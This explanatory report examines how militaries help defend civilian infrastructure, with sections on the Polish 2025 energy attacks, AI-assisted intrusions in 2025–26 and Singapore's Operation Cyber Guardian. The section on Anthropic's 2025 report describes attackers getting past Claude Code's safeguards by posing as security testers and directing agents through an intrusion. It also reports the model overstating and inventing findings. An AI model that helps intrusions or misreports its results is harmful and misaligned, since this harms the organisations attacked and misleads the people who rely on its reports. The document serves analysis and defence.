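# Military cyber units and the defence of civilian infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks

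## Why would armed forces defend a phone company or a water plant?

Military cyber units work on computer networks under military command, and their members may be regulars, reservists or volunteers. When they defend civilian infrastructure, they protect networks that civilians own and run, such as those of telephone companies, power stations and waterworks. Singapore, Estonia, the United States, Japan, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom have each had to decide whether to allow this, and on what terms. The company that runs a network normally defends it, so the use of military units needs explaining.

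### What counts as critical, and who defends it

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, telecoms, transport and hospitals. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress wrote an influential definition covering systems "so vital" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. This definition has been hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts how the federal list of key assets grew from 160 in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. A tighter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. The American military's whole Cyber Mission Force has 133 teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and because it must also protect military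 networks and support operations abroad, it could not guard all of these assets day to day.

The operator, the company or public body that owns or runs a system, handles its day-to-day defence. Operators are often private. Companies own more than 80 percent of American energy infrastructure, according to a US government figure cited on the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* page. The operator holds the passwords, employs the engineers and knows what normal activity on its network looks like. In Singapore, staff at the phone companies discovered the breach that led to Operation Cyber Guardian, the 2025–26 response in which soldiers worked alongside five civilian agencies. Josephine Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation Cyber Guardian Engagement*, told such companies that they were "at the frontlines".

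An attack on one company can harm many others. The US standards agency NIST gives an example in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. A power company loses the microwave link to a large generating unit, the unit drops off the grid, a substation loses power, and the resulting blackout reaches refineries, water treatment and sewage works. A company deciding how much to spend on security has little reason to count losses that fall on others. It may also keep quiet about a breach because, according to the Congressional Research Service, reporting one can bring reputational, legal or regulatory trouble. This is the basic case for help from the state. Whether the armed forces should provide that help is a separate question that depends a good deal on what they would have to do.

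### An intrusion from entry to recovery

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 show the stages well, because the civilian response team CERT Polska has published unusually full accounts of the attacks. Attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. These were the first purely destructive cyberattacks on the country's energy sector, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

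The attackers entered the larger heating plant's network through a device at its edge that served as both a firewall and a gateway for remote staff. Several accounts on it needed only a password. (Better-equipped groups may use a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists when attackers first exploit it, as the intruders in Singapore did.) CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the attackers then moved to a machine that staff used to reach other systems, and from there to the server that decides who may log in where. In July 2025 they copied its entire database of accounts.

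The earliest traces of the intruders date from March, nine months before the attack, and much of the early activity took place during office hours. The intruders favoured machines with "scada" in their names. SCADA is the software a control room uses to monitor and control distant equipment. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind the spring and December intrusions, though it found a consistent pattern. Such a long, hidden presence is typical of an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and usually state-linked group that stays in a network for months or years. One such group, Volt Typhoon, has been found in American energy, water, transport and telecoms networks. The head of the US civilian cyber agency told Congress in 2024 that the group was preparing to launch destructive attacks in a crisis.

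Threat hunting, the search for intruders whom automatic alarms have missed, belongs to this quiet stage. In Poland, detection came only after the attackers had started a wiper, a program that destroys data, on more than 100 machines at the larger plant. Antivirus software did not recognise the wiper, but a monitoring tool stopped it when it began to alter decoy files that the tool had planted. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also failed. The monitoring software had flagged a probable theft of passwords months earlier, yet intruders could still move around the network at the end of the year.

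After detection comes containment, which stops the intruder from going further, usually by isolating machines and disabling accounts. Eviction is harder, since it means removing the intruder and closing every way back in. At the Polish manufacturer, the attackers had left scripts on the firewall that ran every week, collected a privileged user's password and sent it to a chat channel under their control. Staff who changed the password and went home would have handed over the new one. (Part of the wiper in that attack was probably the work of a language model, an early trace of AI in this kind of sabotage.)

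Recovery, the last stage, often begins too soon. At the smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, a steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped at around seven in the morning. Contractors were on site, so the plant assumed they had made a mistake and reported the matter for information only. Staff started repairs at about 7:30. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* later established that the attacker was in the network until about 10:10. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded saved programs, which kept the outage short, and nobody lost heating, but the reset also erased the controllers' logs.

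Investigators then needed more than three months to trace the attack back to its point of entry. The attackers had broken into a wind farm and used a mobile router there to enter a private mobile network belonging to the local grid operator. A misconfiguration let any device on that network reach any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password.

CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack only because it already knew of similar events elsewhere. The plant had a sensible but wrong explanation based on its own turbine and contractors. A body that hears from many operators can spot patterns that no single operator can, and it need not be military.

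### Why pumps and breakers are harder to repair

An office computer can usually be restarted without harm, but restarting plant equipment may stop the process it runs. According to NIST, operators of such equipment often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both vendor and operator need to test a software update before anyone installs it. Plant equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and sometimes runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes. Support may come from a single vendor, who may withdraw it if the operator adds another company's security product. Many devices cannot keep proper logs, so threat hunters have little evidence to examine. Safety comes before security, so a protective measure that makes the plant more dangerous is unacceptable.

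The attack on Polish wind and solar sites shows what repair can involve. The attackers loaded corrupt firmware, a device's built-in software, onto controllers, which then restarted endlessly. They reset other devices, changed the passwords and assigned unusable network addresses to slow the repair. The turbines and panels kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely. Substations of this type usually have no staff on site. If a device cannot check that new firmware is genuine, an attacker can ruin it permanently, as Manufacturing Business Technology noted of the case, and somebody then has to bring a replacement.

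Soldiers who have trained on office networks may be of limited use in a pumping station, and a well-meant fix could stop a turbine just as an attack could. The smaller heating plant's quick recovery depended on people who knew the machinery and had saved copies of its control programs. Any outside help has to work through those people.

### Who ordinarily does what

The United States has set out the usual division of labour in most detail. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that leads its national cyber defence. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, keeps to a scheme that dates from 2016. Under the scheme, a private victim runs and pays for its own response. CISA offers technical help on request and warns others who may be exposed to the same attack. The FBI gathers evidence and tries to establish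 who was responsible. The intelligence agencies share what they know about the attacker, where possible in a form that people without security clearances can use.

The armed forces are the last resort for defending civilian infrastructure. They defend their own networks and help defence contractors who ask. They may help others if a lead civilian agency requests it and the Pentagon approves, or if the president orders it, but the help depends on what other military missions need at the time. State governors can also use the National Guard, the part-time force that each state shares with the federal government.

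The civilian half of this scheme has been less steady lately. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the arrangements under which companies and officials had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence, and told federal bodies to pass most of that work to the states. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service, a replacement was still under consideration. The service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that all six pillars of the national cyber strategy the White House released on 6 March 2026 mirror earlier policy. But if civilian agencies have less to offer, operators may look elsewhere for help, and the armed forces are an obvious option.

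### For and against soldiers

Few people can track a skilled intruder through an unfamiliar network, and armed forces have some of them. A government can also mobilise reservists, who may otherwise work in technology jobs that pay more than a waterworks could. Some attackers have the backing of foreign states with what Teo called "formidable resources both in manpower and technology", and countries keep armed forces to protect themselves from hostile states. Military cyber units also tend to work closely with the intelligence services that follow these groups abroad. As of late 2024, the same US general led the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

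However, many countries restrict by law what their forces may do at home, and *Cyber Defence in NATO Countries* (2021), from the Rome-based Istituto Affari Internazionali, singles out the limits on Germany's. Companies that hesitate to tell a regulator about a breach may be even more reluctant to let soldiers read their network traffic. A hostile state is also most likely to attack the water supply in a crisis, when the armed forces will most need their specialists for their own operations.

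Of these reasons, the scarcity of skilled people is the least specific to the armed forces, because a state could pay the same people to work for a civilian agency. Intelligence looks like a stronger reason, but Singapore also passes classified threat information directly to operators, so they can receive it without a soldier's involvement. The likely presence of a foreign state explains why a government cares, and perhaps why it wants its armed forces to be familiar with the networks before a war, but it does not show that soldiers are better than civilians at cleaning infected servers.

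### Three designs

Governments that do use the military have broadly three designs to choose from. Under a call-out on request, as in the American federal scheme, the military helps only after a civilian authority or an operator asks. This keeps soldiers out of civilian networks in ordinary times, but those who arrive may never have seen the network before. Under a standing deployment, military teams work with operators before any incident, so they already know the equipment and the staff when one happens, but the operator has to accommodate them all year.

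A volunteer unit consists of civilians, typically with technical jobs, who train in their spare time under military command and serve when the country needs them. In a comparison of such forces reported by the Australian newspaper Grenfell Record, Dan Svantesson of Bond University pointed to Estonia's "long tradition of a cyber home guard" and to effective units in Finland. Volunteers choose to join, whereas reservists may have a legal duty to serve.

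In practice, countries mix these designs. The first two determine when the military steps in and the third determines who serves, so a country can have volunteers who come only on request. There is also no standard model of a reserve. The *Study on the Use of Reserve Forces in Military Cybersecurity* (2020), from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zürich, examined the structure and difficulties of these forces. According to Concordiam's *At The Ready*, their form varied significantly among the six countries compared: Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Switzerland and the United States.

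### Inside the network and outside it

Threat hunting, containment, eviction, repair and blocking traffic from an attacker's address all take place inside the operator's own network, with the operator's agreement. Active cyber defence is the usual term for a policy that also allows action against an attacker's own systems to stop an attack, such as breaking into a server to shut it down. American doctrine uses the phrase "defend forward", which the Congressional Research Service explains as disrupting hostile activity at its source, even when it falls below the level of armed conflict. A 2018 law allows the Pentagon to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against a systematic campaign of attacks on the United States.

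The word "defensive" doesn't show which of the two a unit is doing, because the American military also uses it for some operations beyond its own networks. The distinction depends on whose machines the soldiers are accessing and who gave permission. The phrase "the attacker's systems" can also mislead. The attackers in the Polish case worked partly through rented servers and Cisco routers that they had broken into, so anyone who struck back at the source would have first hit other victims' equipment, possibly in an uninvolved country.

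## How has AI changed attacks on infrastructure?

Investigators found one trace of AI in the Polish attacks of December 2025, a wiper that a language model had probably written in part. A year later, attackers give far more of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a chain of actions with little or no human involvement between steps. The effect on power companies and waterworks is harder to establish than it appears from headlines, because news stories often mix real attacks with laboratory tests and predictions.

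### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one campaign in unusual detail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

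A human operator started each attack by naming a target. Software that the group had built then split the job into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The operators got past the model's safeguards by pretending to be security professionals running a test. The agents surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, tried those passwords elsewhere and sorted the data they copied. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

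Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and pattern of the activity, which peaked at thousands of requests, often several per second. The model also slowed the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

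The 80 to 90 percent figure warrants caution because it measures labour, and a person who spends ten minutes deciding whether to break into a government agency has still made the decision that matters. Speed alone doesn't prove much, since ordinary scanning software also sends requests faster than anyone can type. The group relied mostly on freely available testing tools, so a competent crew with conventional scripts might have had some of the same successes. Anthropic also sells the product whose abilities it was describing, and it named no victims and published no server addresses or similar clues that would help other defenders look for the same intruders.

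However, Anthropic could see the instructions that the attackers gave the model, which few other investigators of an intrusion can. The claim that an AI agent did much of the work is therefore better supported than most later claims of this kind. The campaign doesn't show how AI affects sabotage, because the group wanted information and Anthropic describes no attempt to stop or damage anything.

### The autumn of 2026

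The 2025 group had to build its own system, but by autumn 2026 attackers could download one. Officials call these programs "agentic offensive frameworks". They are designed for authorised security testing, and they connect an AI model to hacking tools so that it can work through an intrusion. The developer of the best-known framework, ARTEX, closed its source code on 8 October 2026, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). The centre also cites Microsoft's finding that a Chinese actor had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

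On 24 November three officials of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's civilian cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. None of the weaknesses was new, and the AI tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", as Martin (2026) quotes the officials in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers had become faster and more persistent, at low cost, by pairing software frameworks with open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The officials thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

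CISA reached much the same view a week later, having responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that AI hacking frameworks let attackers hit more targets faster, but changed neither their tactics nor the flaws they exploited. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) also reports that Switzerland's cyber agency had just confirmed its first cases in which an AI agent helped to carry out an intrusion, with critical infrastructure operators among the victims. Italy's cyber agency had observed six agents working together. One assigned tasks and reviewed the results while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found weaknesses, broke in and maintained access. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours and in some cases wrote new malicious code during the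 attack to get past security software.

The FBI followed with a notice on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). According to the FBI, attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, "across multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration order tells federal bodies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase implies nothing about how capable the tools are.

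The phrase "attacks on critical infrastructure" is broad, and here it seems to mean mostly attacks on the office and web systems of organisations in those sectors. The traces the FBI asks defenders to look for concern login pages, email, cloud accounts and personnel software, and none concerns the computers that run pumps or breakers. A water company can still suffer badly when someone breaks into its email.

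### AI and industrial controllers

There is less evidence about attacks on plant equipment, but it is more worrying. On 19 August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned of a campaign against a widely used family of Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. Unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts for exploiting the devices and had disguised the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies called this "an active threat" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They described it as reconnaissance, probably in preparation for causing physical effects later, and reported no such effects so far. Many owners don't know that their controllers can be reached from the internet, because an outside vendor set up the connection.

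Canada's cyber centre issued a similar warning in September about attackers who used AI to find and attack exposed control systems. It listed energy, water, chemicals, food, manufacturing and commercial buildings among the affected sectors. Elsewhere, the centre says it has seen servers running ARTEX target Canadian organisations for months, but notes that this doesn't mean anyone got in. Dozens of American water utilities also reported intrusions in August, allegedly by Iranian hackers, but Greig's account doesn't describe any use of AI in them.

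*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on research in which Claude helped work out ways to attack controllers that water utilities use. Such tests show that a model can help someone who already wants to attack these controllers. They leave open whether anyone has used a model this way against a working plant, with staff who notice when a tank level looks wrong.

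In November the head of the NCSC predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). The Swiss cases had already met a loose definition of such attacks in another country, so the prediction is best read as one about serious disruption. The agency also argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. This is consistent with its finding that current tools offer nothing new, because the attacks its officials had seen ran largely on cheap models, and the best models are much stronger.

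### Which parts of an intrusion go faster

AI helps attackers most in the early stages of an attack. An agent can list everything a company exposes to the internet, match it against known flaws and try them one after another. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques". Each step may be old, but a person used to have to look at the result of one before choosing the next. Agents also change a failed attempt and repeat it within moments.

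How much faster AI makes attacks is uncertain. The Canadian centre writes that work which once took days or weeks can now take minutes, but the cases with timings suggest hours. Johnson reports one from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina, asked a model to find a way in and gave it almost no further guidance. After 90 minutes it had found and used a weakness, close to the lower end of the one to four hours in Anthropic's example.

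Once inside a network, agents can map it, test stolen passwords against one system after another, and sort what they find. The attackers in the Anthropic case also had Claude keep notes on its progress, and they seem to have passed their access on to other teams for longer operations. A new operator could use these notes to continue an intrusion without redoing the work.

The agent still needs an opening, and for now it mostly finds ones that defenders have neglected. There were plenty in the Polish attacks, including remote-access accounts protected only by a password and a controller that still had its factory login. Automated searching is good at finding such weaknesses, so operators who have put off routine maintenance have lost the most.

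People still choose the targets, set the goals and oversee the operation, according to the Canadian centre, which says that attacks "are not yet fully autonomous". People also largely decide how long to wait before attacking. A group such as Volt Typhoon gets in early and then waits for a crisis, so the timing depends on politics. AI agents could shorten the weeks it takes to get in, but they may be poorly suited to the waiting because, as the NCSC officials pointed out, intrusions at this speed and scale create a lot of activity that defenders can detect.

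The most disputed obstacle for attackers is the need to know the particular plant. An attacker who wants to damage a turbine, or let the wrong amount of a chemical into a reservoir, has to know what each controller does and how the safety systems will respond. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, thinks this protects operators less than they hope. He told Greig that the August reconnaissance was "the first half of an effects operation", and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done.

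He is probably right about crude disruption, since the attackers at the Polish wind and solar sites ruined equipment without needing to understand much about generating power. More precise sabotage would take detailed knowledge of a plant, and none of the attacks that these agencies describe shows an AI system supplying it.

### Where AI's part is asserted without evidence

Investigators rarely see the attacker's screen, so they infer the use of AI from how the attack behaves. The FBI's signs of AI use include very fast decisions, quick changes after a failed request, and the immediate use of newly found passwords. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic. These clues are useful, but attackers can alter or fake a name, and a well-written conventional program can also be fast. The strongest evidence comes from people who have seen the attacker's instructions to the AI, as Anthropic had,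 and as Loui apparently had in the Argentine case.

Much of the public record is weaker than that. On 30 November the Canadian government disclosed several weeks of unauthorised activity in its networks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) says the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools, but gives no reasons. The Canadian Press' *Federal government detects potential AI-powered cyberthreat* (2026) says "may be", while the headline of AP's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026) states it as fact. AP also reported that the foreign ministry had found a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November.

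By 2 December the summary of *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) had also dropped the hedge, stating that AI "was used in recent penetrations" of American and Canadian systems. It cites no official or evidence for this. The claim about American systems is better supported, since CISA had responded to such incidents itself and named the tools.

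Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital matters, said that years could once pass between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers, and that AI could cut this to hours or even minutes. This is a forecast, so we can learn little from it about any particular break-in. According to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he also named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of cyber threats. The report gives this as one reason why NATO's yearly spending on cyber defence has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

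Official sources use terms such as "numerous" and "a marked rise" rather than giving counts, so the size of the increase is unclear. Part of it may also reflect greater attention. Once an agency has published the signs of ARTEX, defenders look for them and recognise attacks that they would previously have classed as ordinary scanning. This seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, because agencies in several countries saw the same change within a few weeks and some of them traced it to servers running the tools.

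### What has changed most

AI has probably changed attacks on infrastructure most by reducing the skilled labour each one takes, which lets attackers try more targets. When someone had to spend days on each network, a small waterworks was often not worth the trouble. An attacker with a free framework and a cheap model can now try it along with a few hundred others. This matters a great deal for infrastructure because many operators are small and have few security staff. It also weakens the assumption that only a determined state would attack them.

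AI has also made attacks faster. Defenders in Poland had months to notice the intruders, but an intrusion that takes an afternoon gives far fewer chances. The FBI now advises organisations to let their systems revoke stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, with people reviewing the action afterwards.

The evidence on whether AI reduces the skill attackers need is mixed. The 2025 campaign that Anthropic reported doesn't resolve the question, because the group behind it had money and experience. A later report by the company is more relevant. An article about it, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026), mentions a workshop for making hacking tools run by Chinese undergraduates. The US agencies behind the August advisory also believe that AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise needed to write tools for attacking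 industrial equipment. Yet Ian Gray of the intelligence firm Flashpoint told CyberScoop that criminals on Russian-language forums were still asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run the frameworks. He is watching for hosted services that would run them for these criminals and charge per use, as the ransomware trade already does.

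## How does Singapore bring soldiers onto civilian networks?

Singapore has one of the best-documented recent cases of soldiers hunting for intruders inside private companies' networks. The intruders, who had broken into phone companies, were patient and skilled, unlike the hurried AI-assisted attackers of autumn 2026, and holding them back took more than eleven months. The armed forces have since begun matching reservists to particular industries and practising against AI agents. The law has changed less, and the main cybersecurity statute still gives conscripts a role only as technical advisers.

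### A civilian agency in the lead

The government set up the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), Singapore's civilian cyber agency, in 2015. CSA belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information manages it. One purpose of the 2018 Cybersecurity Act was to authorise CSA to lead efforts to prevent and respond to attacks, as the minister Janil Puthucheary explained in *Opening Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the 2nd Reading* of a bill to amend the Act. CSA supervises operators jointly with their industry regulators, such as the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for phone companies.

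In 2022 Singapore's armed forces gained a fourth service beside the army, navy and air force, the Digital and Intelligence Service. It took over the work of the earlier Defence Cyber Organisation, according to Shephard Media's *Singapore to stand up fourth armed service for digital domain*, and its tasks include early warning, intelligence and digital defence. In March 2025 the service put its cybersecurity units under a single Defence Cyber Command. Yong (2025) reports in *DIS Sets Up Two Commands to Counter Cyber Threats* that the command has two new groups. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Group assesses and warns of threats, while the Cyber Protection Group works with CSA and other government bodies on defence. Soldiers who enter a phone company's network come from the Cyber Protection Group.

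A third body, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), is harder to classify because it belongs to the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) but is outside the armed forces. It develops advanced cybersecurity tools and tracks the most capable attackers. Two of the six agencies that ministers describe as working together answer to the defence minister.

Two documents set out how these bodies cooperate. CSA and the military service signed a Joint Operations Agreement in November 2022, which MINDEF's *National Agencies Tackle Cyber Threats at Inaugural Cyber Defence Exercise* (2022) describes as a framework for joint operations and for building up skills and equipment. Government agencies had also written a classified doctrine together in 2020. According to Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, it sets out what the public and private sectors should each do during an incident. People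 also move between the military and CSA. Brigadier-General Edward Chen signed the 2022 agreement for the military, and by November 2025 an Edward Chen, apparently the same man, was a deputy chief executive of CSA.

### What investigators may demand

The *Cybersecurity Act 2018* gives its powers to the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, who can authorise others to use them. The Act regulates "critical information infrastructure", meaning computers that an essential service cannot run without. The Commissioner designates such a system for five years by writing to its owner. The notice doesn't have to appear in the government gazette, so outsiders may not know which systems the law covers.

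Section 19 applies to any cyber threat or incident that comes to the Commissioner's notice. Investigators can summon people to answer questions and demand records. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$5,000, up to six months in prison, or both. A confidentiality clause in a contract is not a reasonable excuse, but a duty of secrecy under the law or professional rules is.

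Section 20 lets investigators access the network itself in serious cases, such as a risk of significant harm to designated infrastructure or of disruption to an essential service. They can search an affected computer, copy data from it and scan it for weaknesses. They can require the owner to let them connect their own equipment or install their own software. They can also order the owner to remove malicious programs, install updates or take infected machines off the network. After reasonable notice, they can enter the building.

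Investigators normally need the owner's consent to take a machine away. The Commissioner can override a refusal after consulting the owner, but only if the investigation needs the machine, no less disruptive method would work, and the benefit outweighs the harm to the owner's business. Anyone who disobeys an investigator's order without a reasonable excuse risks a fine of up to S$25,000 or two years in prison. The section does not require a judge's approval beforehand.

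Section 22 of the *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (Singapore Statutes Online) lets the Commissioner appoint "cybersecurity technical experts" to help with an investigation. Those eligible include public officers, suitably qualified private individuals, and full-time national servicemen in the armed forces or the police. The Act defines a full-time national serviceman as someone liable for the full-time part of national service, Singapore's system of conscription, so the term excludes reservists who have already completed that part. The experts give whatever technical advice the investigator asks for. The section does not empower them to question people, enter buildings or search computers, and the Commissioner can end an appointment at any time.

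Under section 23, the minister can respond to a serious and imminent threat to an essential service or national security, among other things, by signing a certificate that authorises or directs "any person or organisation" to take the necessary measures. These can include passing on information from a computer in real time. The certificate overrides contracts and most other legal restrictions, though not legal privilege. Those who act under it in good faith are immune from civil and criminal liability, and those who refuse without a reasonable excuse face up to ten years in prison. The wording seems broad enough to cover a military unit, though the section doesn't mention one.

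### Operation Cyber Guardian

Staff at the phone companies noticed the intruders first and told CSA and the companies' regulator, IMDA. Neither agency has said when, but the official account of 9 February 2026, Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026), puts the length of the response at more than eleven months, so it must have begun by early March 2025. The armed forces inaugurated the Defence Cyber Command shortly afterwards, so the military was reorganising its cyber units as the operation got under way.

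On 18 July 2025, K Shanmugam, then the coordinating minister for national security, told the public that a group known as UNC3886 was attacking Singapore's critical infrastructure. He withheld further details to protect the operation. A day later the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said that selected military units would work with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). *Singapore military called in to combat cyberattack* (2025), an AFP report published by The Express Tribune, said there had been "no reported breaches so far". Outside experts have linked the group to China, but Singapore's government has not named a state.

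CSA disclosed the following February that the group had run a planned campaign against all four major phone companies, M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. In one instance the attackers used a zero-day to get past the firewall at the edge of a company's network. In another they installed rootkits, programs that hide themselves and other malicious software while keeping a way in for the attacker. The defenders then had to run comprehensive checks across the networks, because a machine that showed no signs of intrusion could still be compromised.

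More than 100 people took part from six agencies: CSA, IMDA, CSIT, the Digital and Intelligence Service, the Internal Security Department and GovTech, the government's technology agency. Teo described what a few of them did. Alex Aw, a consultant at CSA, and his team were among the first to respond, and worked to contain the attack and collect evidence. Anson Yap of IMDA and Eugene Tay of the military's Cyber Protection Group led teams that studied the affected networks and hunted for threats inside them. Tay is an ME5, a rank for the armed forces' technical specialists.

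The attackers stole a small amount of technical data. CSA believes it was mostly about the networks and would help the group go further. On one occasion they reached a few critical systems, but did not get far enough to disrupt any service. CSA has found no evidence that they saw or stole customer records, or that they interrupted phone or internet connections.

These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, because the group had tools for covering its tracks and a later search could have missed a theft. Teo compared the attack with two earlier ones, including the 2018 theft of more than 1.5 million patient records from the health group SingHealth. She considered the latest attack potentially more serious because, if the attackers had gone far enough, they could one day have cut off telecoms or internet services.

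It is also unclear whether the group was completely evicted. CSA says that the defenders closed off the group's access points and expanded monitoring at the companies. Teo said more cautiously that the operation had "managed, for now, to limit the attackers' activities". Neither CSA nor Teo declared the networks permanently clean, and officials expect the group to try again.

CSA calls all four companies "targets" and reports unauthorised access to "some parts" of their networks and systems, so it is unclear how many of the four the group entered. It also hasn't named the maker of the firewall or said how long the intruders were inside before anyone noticed. Nor has it said how many of the 100 defenders were soldiers, so outsiders can't judge how much the operation depended on them. Tay's role shows that at least one soldier led work central to the response, but not that the work needed a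 soldier, since a civilian from the regulator was leading the same kind of work.

Responding to one group's campaign against four companies occupied people from six agencies for most of a year. Responding to a second campaign of the same kind, against the power grid for instance, would presumably have required many of the same specialists.

### From emergency help to permanent teams

Less than three weeks after CSA's account, the defence ministry's *Fact Sheet* (MINDEF, 2026) announced a more permanent arrangement called Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams. These teams belong to the Cyber Protection Group and combine career soldiers with national servicemen. The ministry wants to move from "reactive incident response" to a coordinated and proactive strategy against advanced persistent threats. The teams support CSA, so CSA keeps the lead.

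Each team covers one of the eleven sectors that Singapore counts as critical. The teams draw on reservists, whom Singapore calls operationally ready national servicemen, with expertise relevant to their team's sector. Reservists with suitable civilian skills can volunteer through an existing redeployment scheme. This partly answers the doubts about sending soldiers into pumping stations, because someone who maintains control systems for a living may know more about a power company's equipment than any career soldier.

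Redeployment of this kind was already possible. Chan (2025), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing*, told a member of parliament that reservists with relevant skills could move to the Digital and Intelligence Service, and that the service was also recruiting through schools, polytechnics and universities. The new teams give those reservists specific units to join. The ministry also hopes the teams will become communities of specialists who share good practice within a sector.

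The teams were to start work in June 2026 in sectors including telecoms, energy and transport, according to FCC Singapore's *MINDEF to Deploy Sectoral Cybersecurity Teams to Help Protect Essential Services* (2026), a summary of a Straits Times report. The summary describes the new posture as "persistent", which suggests a standing deployment rather than a call-out on request. The official fact sheet doesn't specify the size of the teams, whether they will work inside operators' networks between incidents, or how often reservists will serve. Reservists have other jobs, so the year-round work probably falls to the career soldiers.

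A reservist matched to the telecoms sector because of deep knowledge of it quite likely works for a telecoms company, and might have to examine a competitor's network. The ministry's announcement doesn't discuss this complication. Companies already have similar concerns about sharing data. CSIT's chief executive, Darren Teo, said that his agency had to address their concerns about privacy and competition before they would exchange sensitive information, as Devaraj (2026) reports in *Sharing ‘weak signals’ early vital as cyber threat actors refine tactics*.

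CSIT has its own permanent presence on civilian networks through installed equipment. In October 2025, Shanmugam announced that the centre would have a new unit, the Digital Defence Hub, to counter sophisticated attackers. A year later, Darren Teo said that CSIT had placed sensors in critical infrastructure networks to detect such groups. The hub also encourages operators, security companies and agencies to share "weak signals", meaning suspicious activity that nobody has yet shown to be malicious. Teo said that an operator with a problem used to contact only its IT supplier, and he called the attacks on the phone companies a "good wake-up call".

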